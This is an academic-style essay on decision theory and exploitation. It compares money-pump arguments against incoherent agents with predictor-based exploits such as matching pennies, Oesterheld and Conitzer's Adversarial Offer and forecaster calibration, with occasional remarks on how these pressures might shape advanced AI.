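# Do adversaries select against incoherence or against predictability and transparency?

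## Two ways to exploit an agent

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Some agents choose in ways that let others take money from them, and philosophers and economists have based arguments about rational choice on this fact. In the best-known argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, so competition should push agents toward consistency. But an opponent can also profit from an agent with consistent preferences if the opponent can predict what the agent will do.

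### The trader

Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than a cent's worth. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, and after that A for B and a cent. The agent accepts both trades, so it holds A again and has three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start over.

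This is a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a new professor whose preferences among three contracts form a cycle. The professor will give up a little salary for a better title, but prefers the contract with the lowest title to the one with the highest because it pays much more. A dean collects $20 for every swap, or $60 a loop. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the goods are pizza toppings. The victim pays a penny to exchange mushroom for pineapple, then makes two free swaps that lead back to mushroom. One payment is enough to show the loss, because the agent could have kept both the slice and the penny.

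No three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so nobody can describe this agent as trying to get more of a single quantity. An agent is *coherent* if it can be described that way, or more exactly if its preferences and beliefs fit the axioms of expected utility theory, which among other things rule out circular preferences. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with a 30 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 percent chance of one worth 2 has an expected utility of 3 + 1.4 = 4.4. A coherent agent chooses as if it calculated the expected utility of each option and took the highest, whether or not it calculates anything. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who would never put a price on a life. If the administrator's spending saves as many lives as the budget allows,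 it will still fit some consistent price per life.

The simple pump works only on a shortsighted agent. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that, once it holds B, it will pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it stops after the first trade, having paid for something it wanted. Gustafsson shows that a trader can still exploit this agent by changing the order of the offers. The trader first offers to leave the agent alone with A for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses again, C. The agent foresees that it would swap A for C at the last stage. Because it prefers B to C, it would accept B at the stage before. At the start, it is therefore choosing between B and A minus the fee. It prefers A even with the fee, so it pays to keep what it already had.

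The agent can also avoid losing money by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then keeping to that resolution. This is a *policy*, a complete plan that specifies what the agent does, or with what probabilities, in every situation it may meet. Gustafsson rejects this escape because at the last stage the agent still prefers C to A, and he considers it irrational to act against one's own overall preference at the moment of choice. He may be right about rationality, but the trader still can't take money from an agent that keeps to its plan.

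### The predictor

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Let one of them, the predictor, win $1 from the agent if the sides match, and pay the agent $1 if they differ. The agent is coherent. It wants more money and cares about nothing else in the game. If the predictor forecasts the agent's choice with accuracy q and shows the side it expects, the agent loses $1 with probability q and wins $1 with probability 1 − q. Its average loss per round is

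q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars.

At 75 percent accuracy this comes to $0.50 a round. At 50 percent, which is mere guessing, it comes to nothing.

Coherence does not protect the agent here. Suppose it believes that the predictor is equally likely to show heads or tails. Then both of its options have an expected utility of zero, so expected utility theory permits it to show heads every time. The belief is false, but the axioms don't require true beliefs. An agent that learned from its losses would revise the belief and stop always showing heads, though a good predictor might forecast that too.

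The agent can protect itself by flipping a fair coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. A choice made by a random draw with set probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, calculate how much an opponent can gain against each such strategy. If the agent shows heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can gain 2p − 1 a round when p is above one half and 1 − 2p when it is below, so the gain is zero only when p = ½.

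Showing each side half the time is not enough, however. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. Pavlovic and colleagues also consider a player who tosses a coin on every second round and alternates on the rounds between. Heads and tails are again equally frequent, but an opponent who spots the alternation will guess right on all of the patterned rounds and half of the others. That 75 percent accuracy costs the player $0.50 a round, the same as before.

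People leave such patterns without meaning to. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, had 30 volunteers play 150 rounds against a program that modeled how many steps ahead each player was reasoning. At the lowest level, a player expects the opponent to repeat its last move. At the next, the player expects the opponent to think that way and responds accordingly. The program estimated how each volunteer moved between levels after a win or a loss, and it beat 27 of the 30. When it chose at random for another 150 rounds against the same volunteers, it roughly broke even. To make the program's method harder to work out, the designers had it go against its forecast about one time in twenty, even when its estimate of a player's level was certain.

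A small edge is enough to profit over a long game. Tian and colleagues cite a guessing machine, described by the engineer D. W. Hagelbarger in 1956, that won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53 percent. At $1 a play, it would have earned $641.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If the predictor shows heads, the agent's best response is tails. But if the agent shows tails, the predictor's best response is also tails, which gives the agent a reason to switch to heads. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) describes the same problem in a football penalty kick, where the goalkeeper tries to guess the kicker's side and each guess about the other's reasoning undermines itself. Game theory's standard account of where careful players should end up is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.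 Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose each side with probability one half.

### Three grades of exploitation

An *exploiter* here is a party that gains by choosing offers or moves that leave the agent worse off than it could have been. This definition covers harms of quite different severity. The trader inflicts a *sure loss*, which leaves the agent poorer whatever happens. The predictor inflicts an *expected loss*, where the agent may win any particular round but on average does worse than if it had walked away. An agent can also get a *smaller share*, meaning it gains something but less than it could have. Suppose a buyer values a painting at $100 and will accept any price that leaves it better off. A seller who knows this asks $99. The buyer gains $1, but might have paid only $60 if the seller had not known its limit.

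Some grades of exploitation are stronger criticisms of an agent than others. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that no decision method can get the largest possible payoff in every situation, since someone could always set up a problem that rewards agents just for using a rival method. Getting a smaller share is therefore weak evidence of a defect. They take it much more seriously when an agent loses money it could have kept by declining to play, partly because this gives other people a reason to seek the agent out. That reason seems to apply more widely than they suggest, because the seller of the painting also profits from finding buyers whose limits he knows, even though none of them loses anything by the sale.

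In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a version of matching pennies in which every prize is positive, so no player leaves with less than it brought. The models had access to a random-number generator. Against four of the six, an opponent that had studied a sample of the model's choices could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. When the two players' prizes add up to a fixed total, as in the simplest version of the game, such a gain comes entirely out of the other player's share.

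Whether the predictor can exploit an agent also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that knew the predictor's accuracy, was free to leave, and treated its own choice as evidence of the forecast would decline to play. It would lose only if it didn't know the accuracy or couldn't leave, as a goalkeeper can't when the referee awards a penalty. Not every coherent agent reasons this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who knows that a seller forecasts his choices with 75 percent accuracy, and who is free to buy nothing. He still buys, at an expected loss, because he reasons that his choice cannot change a forecast already made. Gustafsson counts a money pump against an agent's preferences only if the exploiter uses no knowledge that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The trader can meet this condition, but the predictor,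 as described here, does not. So the loss at matching pennies does not show that the agent is irrational, which is what a money pump is meant to show. But the agent still has less money, and that matters for the question of what competition does to agents.

### Predictable and transparent agents

Predictability and transparency are different properties, though writers on exploitation often treat them as the same. An agent is *predictable* if an opponent can forecast its choice better than chance. It is *transparent* if an opponent can see its preferences, its decision rule or its choice probabilities. A player who truthfully announces that she will choose each move by tossing a fair coin is transparent, but nobody can forecast her next move better than chance. Tian's volunteers disclosed nothing about how they chose, but the program still forecast their choices.

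Icard draws a similar distinction between two opponents in rock-paper-scissors. The first learns the player's probabilities before choosing, so the player should make all three moves equally likely. The second cannot observe the player's strategy but is unusually good at predicting what the player will do, and may already have foreseen a move the player feels drawn to. The distinction disappears for an agent that never randomizes because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, someone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict its behavior perfectly.

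Transparency can also help the agent. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) concerns programs that can read one another's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, so no opponent can defect against FairBot and still benefit from its cooperation. An opponent that reads the code can see this, which gives it a reason to cooperate that it would lack if the code were hidden.

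### What it means to select

Adversaries select against a trait when their exploitation makes it rarer. An exploited agent may lose resources until it can no longer compete. Others may imitate it less, as when investors abandon a strategy that has stopped making money. The people who control the agent may retrain it, or the agent may redesign itself if it can. These processes may favor different traits, and their effects may be weak. For example, losing three cents to a trader won't ruin an agent unless the trader can repeat the exchange many times.

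AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, primarily by Katja Grace) lists what must be true before the threat of loss will lead an agent to repair its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, instead of concluding that losing money is good because each trade was good. Finally, it must be able to change its preferences. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter. Similar conditions apply when a system's creators make the change, although they presumably want the system to share their own preferences, and wanting it to be coherent may add little to that motive. The same conditions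 seem to apply to an agent making itself less predictable, since it may find its predictability even harder to detect than its incoherence.

An agent that can redesign itself may also commit in advance to an act it would refuse on the spot. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. An accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act expected to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so this agent takes both boxes and usually finds the closed one empty. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), such an agent would overwrite its own source code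 beforehand to avoid following the theory in a situation like this, yet would still take both boxes if it faced them unaltered.

### The question and four answers

Opponents can exploit both inconsistent preferences and predictable choices, so it is unclear which traits adversarial pressure favors. The question is hardest to answer for an agent that is coherent but easy to predict.

The coherence view, drawn mainly from Yudkowsky's essay, holds that exploiters punish choices that leave an agent worse off by its own standards, and that agents that avoid such choices behave like expected utility maximizers. The unpredictability view, which draws on Oesterheld and Conitzer's work, holds that an opponent who can predict a maximizer can take its money too, so pressure favors agents that opponents cannot predict. The commitment view holds that pressure favors agents that visibly bind themselves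 to a choice or rule they might later prefer to abandon. For example, if opponents can see that an agent is committed to refusing every offer below a certain amount, they stop making such offers. The policy view holds that these traits are compatible, because a coherent agent chooses among complete plans, and the best plan may call for tossing a coin where being predicted would hurt and making a public commitment where it would help.

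## The view that adversaries punish incoherence

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early version of the case for coherence in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He holds that any agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is open to exploitation, by which he means losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

The loss can occur without a trader. In Omohundro's example, repeated by Yudkowsky, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The inconsistency can also be harder to see than a cycle of three preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with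 5 apples and 1 orange, so however much she likes oranges, she would have done better not to trade. Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy would have left her better off in some respect and worse off in none. Her trades are inconsistent because no single exchange rate between apples and oranges fits them all.

Inconsistent beliefs have the same effect. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60 percent chance of heads and a 70 percent chance of tails, and is offered a promise of 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They will value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will trade a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8.

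The argument's next step is that capable agents will not keep losing things in this way. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out this step for advanced AI before criticizing it. Developers work to make their systems competent, keep the better ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all three processes should reduce exploitability. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an example of behavior that might be corrected. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. The program wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but it weighs them differently in each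 comparison. If the program or its owner notices this inconsistency, they have a reason to fix it.

Grace claims only that this reason makes coherent behavior more likely, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made people coherent. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he suggests that a machine much more intelligent than people may still look coherent to them because they can't spot its mistakes. This version of the argument seems the most defensible, and it makes the result depend on the opponent, since exploiters can punish only the inconsistencies they can find. Bales rejects the claim that advanced AI will be fully immune to exploitation, but he accepts that the threat of exploitation may push it closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where the risk is serious.

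### The four axioms

A mathematical result known as a representation theorem connects consistent preferences with maximizing. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, it will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, so it either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
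- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B.

Exploitability has to be shown by a separate argument for each axiom, because the theorem does not involve losses or opponents. But Omohundro's talk and *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses his predictions, both treat exploitability as part of the theorem. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to one for continuity.

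The trader who sells C, B and A in turn exploits a violation of transitivity. A money pump for violations of independence is less obvious, but Yudkowsky builds one from the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choices between gambles. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. But most people in a separate group prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, although the second pair is the first with the chances of winning halved. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires the reverse.

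Suppose an agent has both preferences. A trader will toss a coin, and the agent gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets whichever option a switch points to, either a sure $1 million (A) or a 90 percent chance of $5 million (B). The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B gives a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, the agent has paid that penny for nothing. If it lands tails, A is now a certain $1 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back and has paid two cents to end up where it started.

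An agent that foresaw the second payment would not make the first. But the trader could start with the switch at B and offer to lock it there for a penny. The agent knows that if the coin lands tails it will want to move the switch to A, and before the toss it wants to prevent that. So it spends a penny to keep a setting it could have kept for free. An agent that could choose B and stick to it would not need the lock. The money pump for independence therefore works only if the agent reconsiders after the toss and looks only at what is still possible.

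Continuity has weaker support. Bales considers an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B over a gamble that carried any risk of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. It must then also prefer A− to every gamble between A and C, so it will pay a penny to remove any risk of C, however small. An expected utility maximizer would not pay if the risk were small enough.

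This may look foolish, but the agent has not suffered a sure loss, because each penny removes a risk it wants removed. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that capable agents would always avoid it. For example, an AI designed to promote wellbeing might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised such an agent an infinite benefit for £100 might still fail, since the agent would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere. Formal models of agents that violate continuity already exist, so a defender of the coherence view could drop the continuity axiom, but would then have a weaker prediction about how agents will behave.

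### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is the most disputed of the four. According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploitation argument for completeness works for artificial agents. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. Suppose an agent has no preference between two job offers. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar a year to either offer will make it prefer that offer. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

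If the jobs are A and B, and A− is job A with a dollar less pay, the agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It might therefore exchange A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it a dollar worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A−, which goes against none of its preferences because it doesn't prefer A− to B. If its other preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy protects it from every pump that exploits a gap. The agent still has the gap, so it is not an expected utility maximizer. Thornley's answer also affects the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for them assume that preferences are complete.

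Defenders of completeness have replied that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so a trader can move it in whichever direction completes a cycle. But the agent doesn't have to accept the swap. Gustafsson himself considers such money pumps implausible as exploitation schemes. The agent may stop at B, and then the trader has only exchanged one good for another.

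He has a stronger reply, which is a pump that the agent cannot escape by luck. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to four offers, moving to the next only if the agent refuses:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B and pay $1.

Refusing all four offers leaves the agent with A for free. Gustafsson assumes that the agent is cautious, so it avoids a step that might turn out worse and cannot turn out better. At the fourth offer, it might accept or refuse. At the third, it therefore takes B, because refusing might leave it with B and a dollar less. At the second, it is choosing between B and A minus $2, and might choose either. At the first, then, refusing might leave it with A minus $2 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A minus $1, so it pays the dollar.

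Thornley's policy works here too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for A will not pay $2, and one that has refused B will not take B with a dollar less. It can therefore turn down all four offers without having to guard against its own later choices. Gustafsson would call the policy irrational, since a refused option is a sunk cost. But the trader still gets nothing from an agent that follows it, and remembering a refused offer is not difficult.

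Another reply is that the policy gradually removes the gaps. After giving up A for B, the agent acts as if it preferred B to A−, and after enough trades it may be hard to distinguish from a maximizer. If it faces many offers it can't foresee, it may need to settle its preferences in advance to avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had. Thornley answers that unforeseen events can leave any agent with a worse outcome than it could have had, including one with complete preferences. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how advanced AI behaves, though he doesn't defend this at length. On balance, the threat of exploitation gives an agent good reason not to trade A for A−, but it doesn't require the agent to have a preference between A and B.

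### What the trader needs to know

Gustafsson's dean can exploit the new professor because somebody has told him what the professor prefers. Bales likewise argues that exploiters would need to know an agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. For example, someone who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences about it.

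Against a shortsighted agent, however, a trader can manage without knowing the preferences in advance. He can keep offering the items in his stock, one at a time, in exchange for whatever the agent is holding plus a cent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. It refuses B, accepts C, then accepts B and then A. The trader has earned three cents and found the cycle in four offers. An agent with consistent preferences over n items would move up its ranking and stop, having paid at most n − 1 cents for improvements it wanted. The trader doesn't have to work out which kind of agent he is dealing with, because the inconsistent one keeps paying. He may need to learn which items to hold back, since an agent that prefers some item D to all the others will stop once it has D.

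General knowledge of people is sometimes enough to exploit their incoherence. If most people have the preferences in the Allais paradox, a trader can offer the switch to strangers and expect some of them to pay twice.

An agent that looks ahead is harder to exploit blindly. In the pump that works on it, the trader first asks for a fee to leave it alone with A, then offers B, then C. If he offers C before B, the agent foresees that it would refuse B at the end and keep A. It will therefore accept C, which it prefers to A, so it refuses to pay the fee. The trader has given up C for A and earned nothing. He could learn from this and try again, but he needs at least a rough model of the agent.

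Hiding its preferences therefore protects an incoherent agent somewhat if it looks ahead, but very little if it does not, because each trade it accepts reveals a preference. It could refuse trades it wants, but then it would also lose the benefit of good ones.

Varying its preferences doesn't help the agent much either. Suppose it accepts each one-cent swap with probability one half, whatever the goods are. The trader can't forecast any single answer, but he earns half a cent per offer on average. After enough swaps, the agent will have paid more than it would ever have given to exchange one item for another. Random choice protects a player in matching pennies because the predictor must pick a side before seeing the player's choice. The trader doesn't need to predict anything, because he gets paid only after the agent accepts. Bales describes a similar problem in democracies, where one government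 may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Each government's preferences are consistent, but the country's can still form a cycle.

Cycles survive in competitive settings, even if they are easy to find. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Bales infers that such cycles do little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Both explanations are plausible. A board doesn't accept an endless series of offers from a stranger, and its members would probably notice if they kept buying the same asset.

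Removing a cycle also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. And an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may not want a consistent successor. If the successor preferred A to C, it would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would regard as paying to be worse off.

### Opponents who know more

An agent that satisfied all four axioms would be safe from money pumps, but most real exploitation takes other forms. Bales points out that fraudsters rely on false information, employers on economic power, and successful investors on a better understanding of the market. An exploiter who finds no cycle in an agent's preferences can use one of these methods instead.

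A coherent agent can still lose money on average to a better-informed opponent, a problem Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote about betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell two tickets at 50 cents each, one that pays $1 if some event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two prices add up to $1, so no combination of these bets can guarantee the agent a loss. But an opponent who knows that the event has an 80 percent chance will buy the first ticket and gain 30 cents on average. If he knew that the chance was 20 percent, he would sell that ticket and gain just as much. Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat the opponent's decision to buy as evidence that the event is more likely than the price implies. This helps only if the agent suspects that the opponent knows more than it does. Otherwise it will keep trading at 50 cents without violating the axioms, which allow false beliefs.

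## The view that adversaries punish predictability

An opponent can also be better informed about the agent itself. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, the seller's only advantage is that she can predict her buyer's choices with 75 percent accuracy. She offers two closed boxes that cost $1 each, and the buyer, who knows how accurate she is, may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she did not expect him to buy.

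Suppose he buys the first box. There is a 75 percent chance that the seller expected this and left the box empty, and a 25 percent chance that she expected something else and put $3 in it. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

The second box is no better, and he could have kept his dollar by walking away.

A buyer who follows causal decision theory takes a box anyway. Nothing he does today can change what is in the boxes, so he asks how likely each one is to hold money without counting his own choice as a clue. Let p₁ be the probability he gives to her having predicted the first box, p₂ the second, and p₀ neither. These add up to 1. The first box is full unless she predicted that he would take it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box, the chance is p₀ + p₁. Adding the two gives

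(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a chance of ½ or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, or $0.50 more than its price. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller. He can see which box he took, so he now thinks it is probably empty, and he knew beforehand that he would think so.

The seller can profit with less accuracy than this. Guessing which of the two boxes the buyer will take would make her right half the time, so let her accuracy be ½ + ε, where ε is her edge over guessing, and let the prize be X dollars. The causal buyer values one of the boxes at X/2 dollars or more, so he will pay $1 for it if X is above 2. The seller pays out the prize with probability ½ − ε, so she profits on average if (½ − ε)X is less than 1, or X is below 2/(1 − 2ε). Any positive ε leaves a range of prizes between these limits. At 75 percent accuracy,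 she can offer any prize between $2 and $4. At 53 percent, the success rate of Hagelbarger's guessing machine, the upper limit is about $2.13. With a prize of $2.06, the buyer values one of the boxes at $1.03 or more, and the seller makes an average of about three cents a sale.

A causal buyer is therefore safe only if the seller can't predict him at all. Few people are that hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The buyer would make money by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict. But under causal decision theory he never strictly prefers the coin, and a seller who can tell that he is tossing one can empty both boxes.

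### Turning the expected loss into a sure one

The rival decision theories calculate expectations differently, so an expected loss may not persuade a causal decision theorist. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller approaches the buyer, who is due to see the boxes on Tuesday, and offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. She makes this offer before the sale because a buyer who foresaw that he would later pay a small fee to return the box might not buy it in the first place.

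On Monday, the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He evaluates that purchase as an outside observer would, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid it, which is a certain loss. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

This version can also meet Gustafsson's condition that the exploiter must not know more than the victim. A third party can make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside. The seller then knows nothing the buyer doesn't, and the buyer still pays.

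The sure loss depends on the buyer being unable to commit on Monday to a plan for both days. If he could, he would see that refusing both offers beats paying $0.20. But committing to a plan wouldn't protect him from the original offer, in which he makes only one decision.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that causal decision theory need not recommend buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer uses the beliefs he had before deliberating. In the version Schwarz prefers, an act must have the highest expected utility according to the buyer's beliefs at the time he chooses it. As he settles on the first box, he becomes confident that it is empty and the second is full, so he prefers the second. If he turns to the second, the reverse happens. If he settles on buying nothing, he becomes confident that both are full. None of his options still looks best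 once he has settled on it, so Schwarz concludes that he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, and the buyer is equally likely to end up with either box, the buyer gains at least $0.50 on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

If the seller can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is intuitively still better than buying, though he could also understand the view that rationality gives no advice here. In that case, a buyer who expects to take a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday.

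This reply may show that causal decision theory doesn't recommend a bad purchase, but it gives a predictable buyer little guidance. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar defense, that anyone the seller can predict isn't following the theory. They find this unsatisfactory because it would mean that a deterministic program could never follow causal decision theory if the seller had read its code. The seller's profit also depends on what the buyer does, whatever the theory would have advised.

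Schwarz also discusses a harder case, from a 2021 paper by Dmitri Gallow, in which staying undecided does not help at the point where the agent pays. The agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A. If he is about to swap, A probably holds the debt and B nothing. If he is about to keep A, then A probably holds nothing and B $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so he pays $60 for it and most likely finds it empty.

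An agent who treats his own choice as evidence of the prediction would keep A and break even. Schwarz answers that the setup, like Newcomb's problem, favors such agents from the start, because the causal agent's first box probably held the debt before he touched it. That may be a fair defense of the causal agent's rationality, but he still loses $60.

### What the seller punishes

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what the act reveals about earlier predictions. In the Adversarial Offer, an evidential buyer reasons that any box he buys will probably be empty, so he values it at 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and keeps his dollar. The causal buyer loses money because the seller can predict him and he ignores this when he values the box. Predictability alone does not explain his loss, since the seller can predict the evidential buyer just as well.

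Predictability still costs the evidential buyer something. The seller usually expects him to decline, so she usually puts $3 in both boxes, and he buys neither. A buyer who chose between the boxes with a coin she couldn't predict would gain at least $0.50 on average. The evidential buyer forgoes this gain, while the causal buyer loses money on average.

Both buyers are coherent. They maximize expected utility and differ only in the probabilities they use, so the axioms don't distinguish the buyer who loses money from the one who doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who protects himself by being less coherent. He uses several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and he judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Neither box then seems worth a dollar, so he buys nothing, although he would still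 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causal buyer with a single set of probabilities has to find at least one box attractive, because the boxes are roughly opposite bets.

This is awkward for the coherence view. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept arguments about sure losses when they support expected utility theory but ignore them after that. They don't claim that evidential decision theory is always safe, and Conitzer had earlier constructed a set of bets that guarantees a loss to some of its followers, based on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper may wake more than once. But the Adversarial Offer narrows the claim that adversaries punish predictability. When an agent is free to leave, adversaries can make it lose money only if it is predictable and doesn't take its predictability into account.

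### Forecasters who cannot decline

Unlike the evidential buyer, a forecaster who has to announce a probability every day can't walk away. Statisticians have studied what an opponent can do to such a forecaster.

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated in the long run. His forecaster starts with probabilities for every possible sequence of events, and each day she states the probability of rain given everything that has happened so far. A critic may choose test days by any rule that uses only what was known before each day's weather. If the test days go on accumulating, the forecaster assigns probability one to the difference between the proportion of rainy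 test days and her average forecast for those days shrinking to zero. Given the past, she expects each day's error to be zero on average, so she expects the errors to average out.

Dawid wrote that this result shook his confidence in the "universal applicability" of coherence. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. After many days, 80 percent of the maximums have been above the temperatures she named. Her probabilities already take the past into account, so coherence requires her to treat tomorrow's figure as an even bet, however bad her record. If she corrects the figure because of that record, she departs from the probabilities she started with and is incoherent, but Dawid thought she should correct it anyway.

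Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, did not find the result unreasonable. He pointed out that nobody could state in advance how every possible discovery would change her forecasts, and that a finite run of errors never contradicts a claim about the infinite future. Both points are correct, but the second does little to help a forecaster who is losing money on her errors now.

An opponent who controls the weather can keep the errors going. In Belot's (2013) *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, the opponent makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50 percent and keeps the day clear otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, had used a less extreme opponent in a proof. In his version, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. If the forecast is 30 percent,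 for example, the chance of rain is 80 percent, and over many days with that forecast it will rain about 80 percent of the time. Since an opponent can do this to any forecasting rule he knows, no coherent forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

The opponent's response has to jump at some point, because if the chance of rain changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would be correct. For instance, if the chance of rain were always 100 percent minus the forecast, a forecast of 50 percent would be correct.

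A coherent forecaster can't even be certain that she is facing the simple opponent. If she were certain and about to say 40 percent, she would have to conclude that it would rain and say 100 percent instead. But then she would have to conclude that it would stay dry. She would have no stable forecast, just as Schwarz's buyer has no stable choice when the seller can foresee how his indecision will end.

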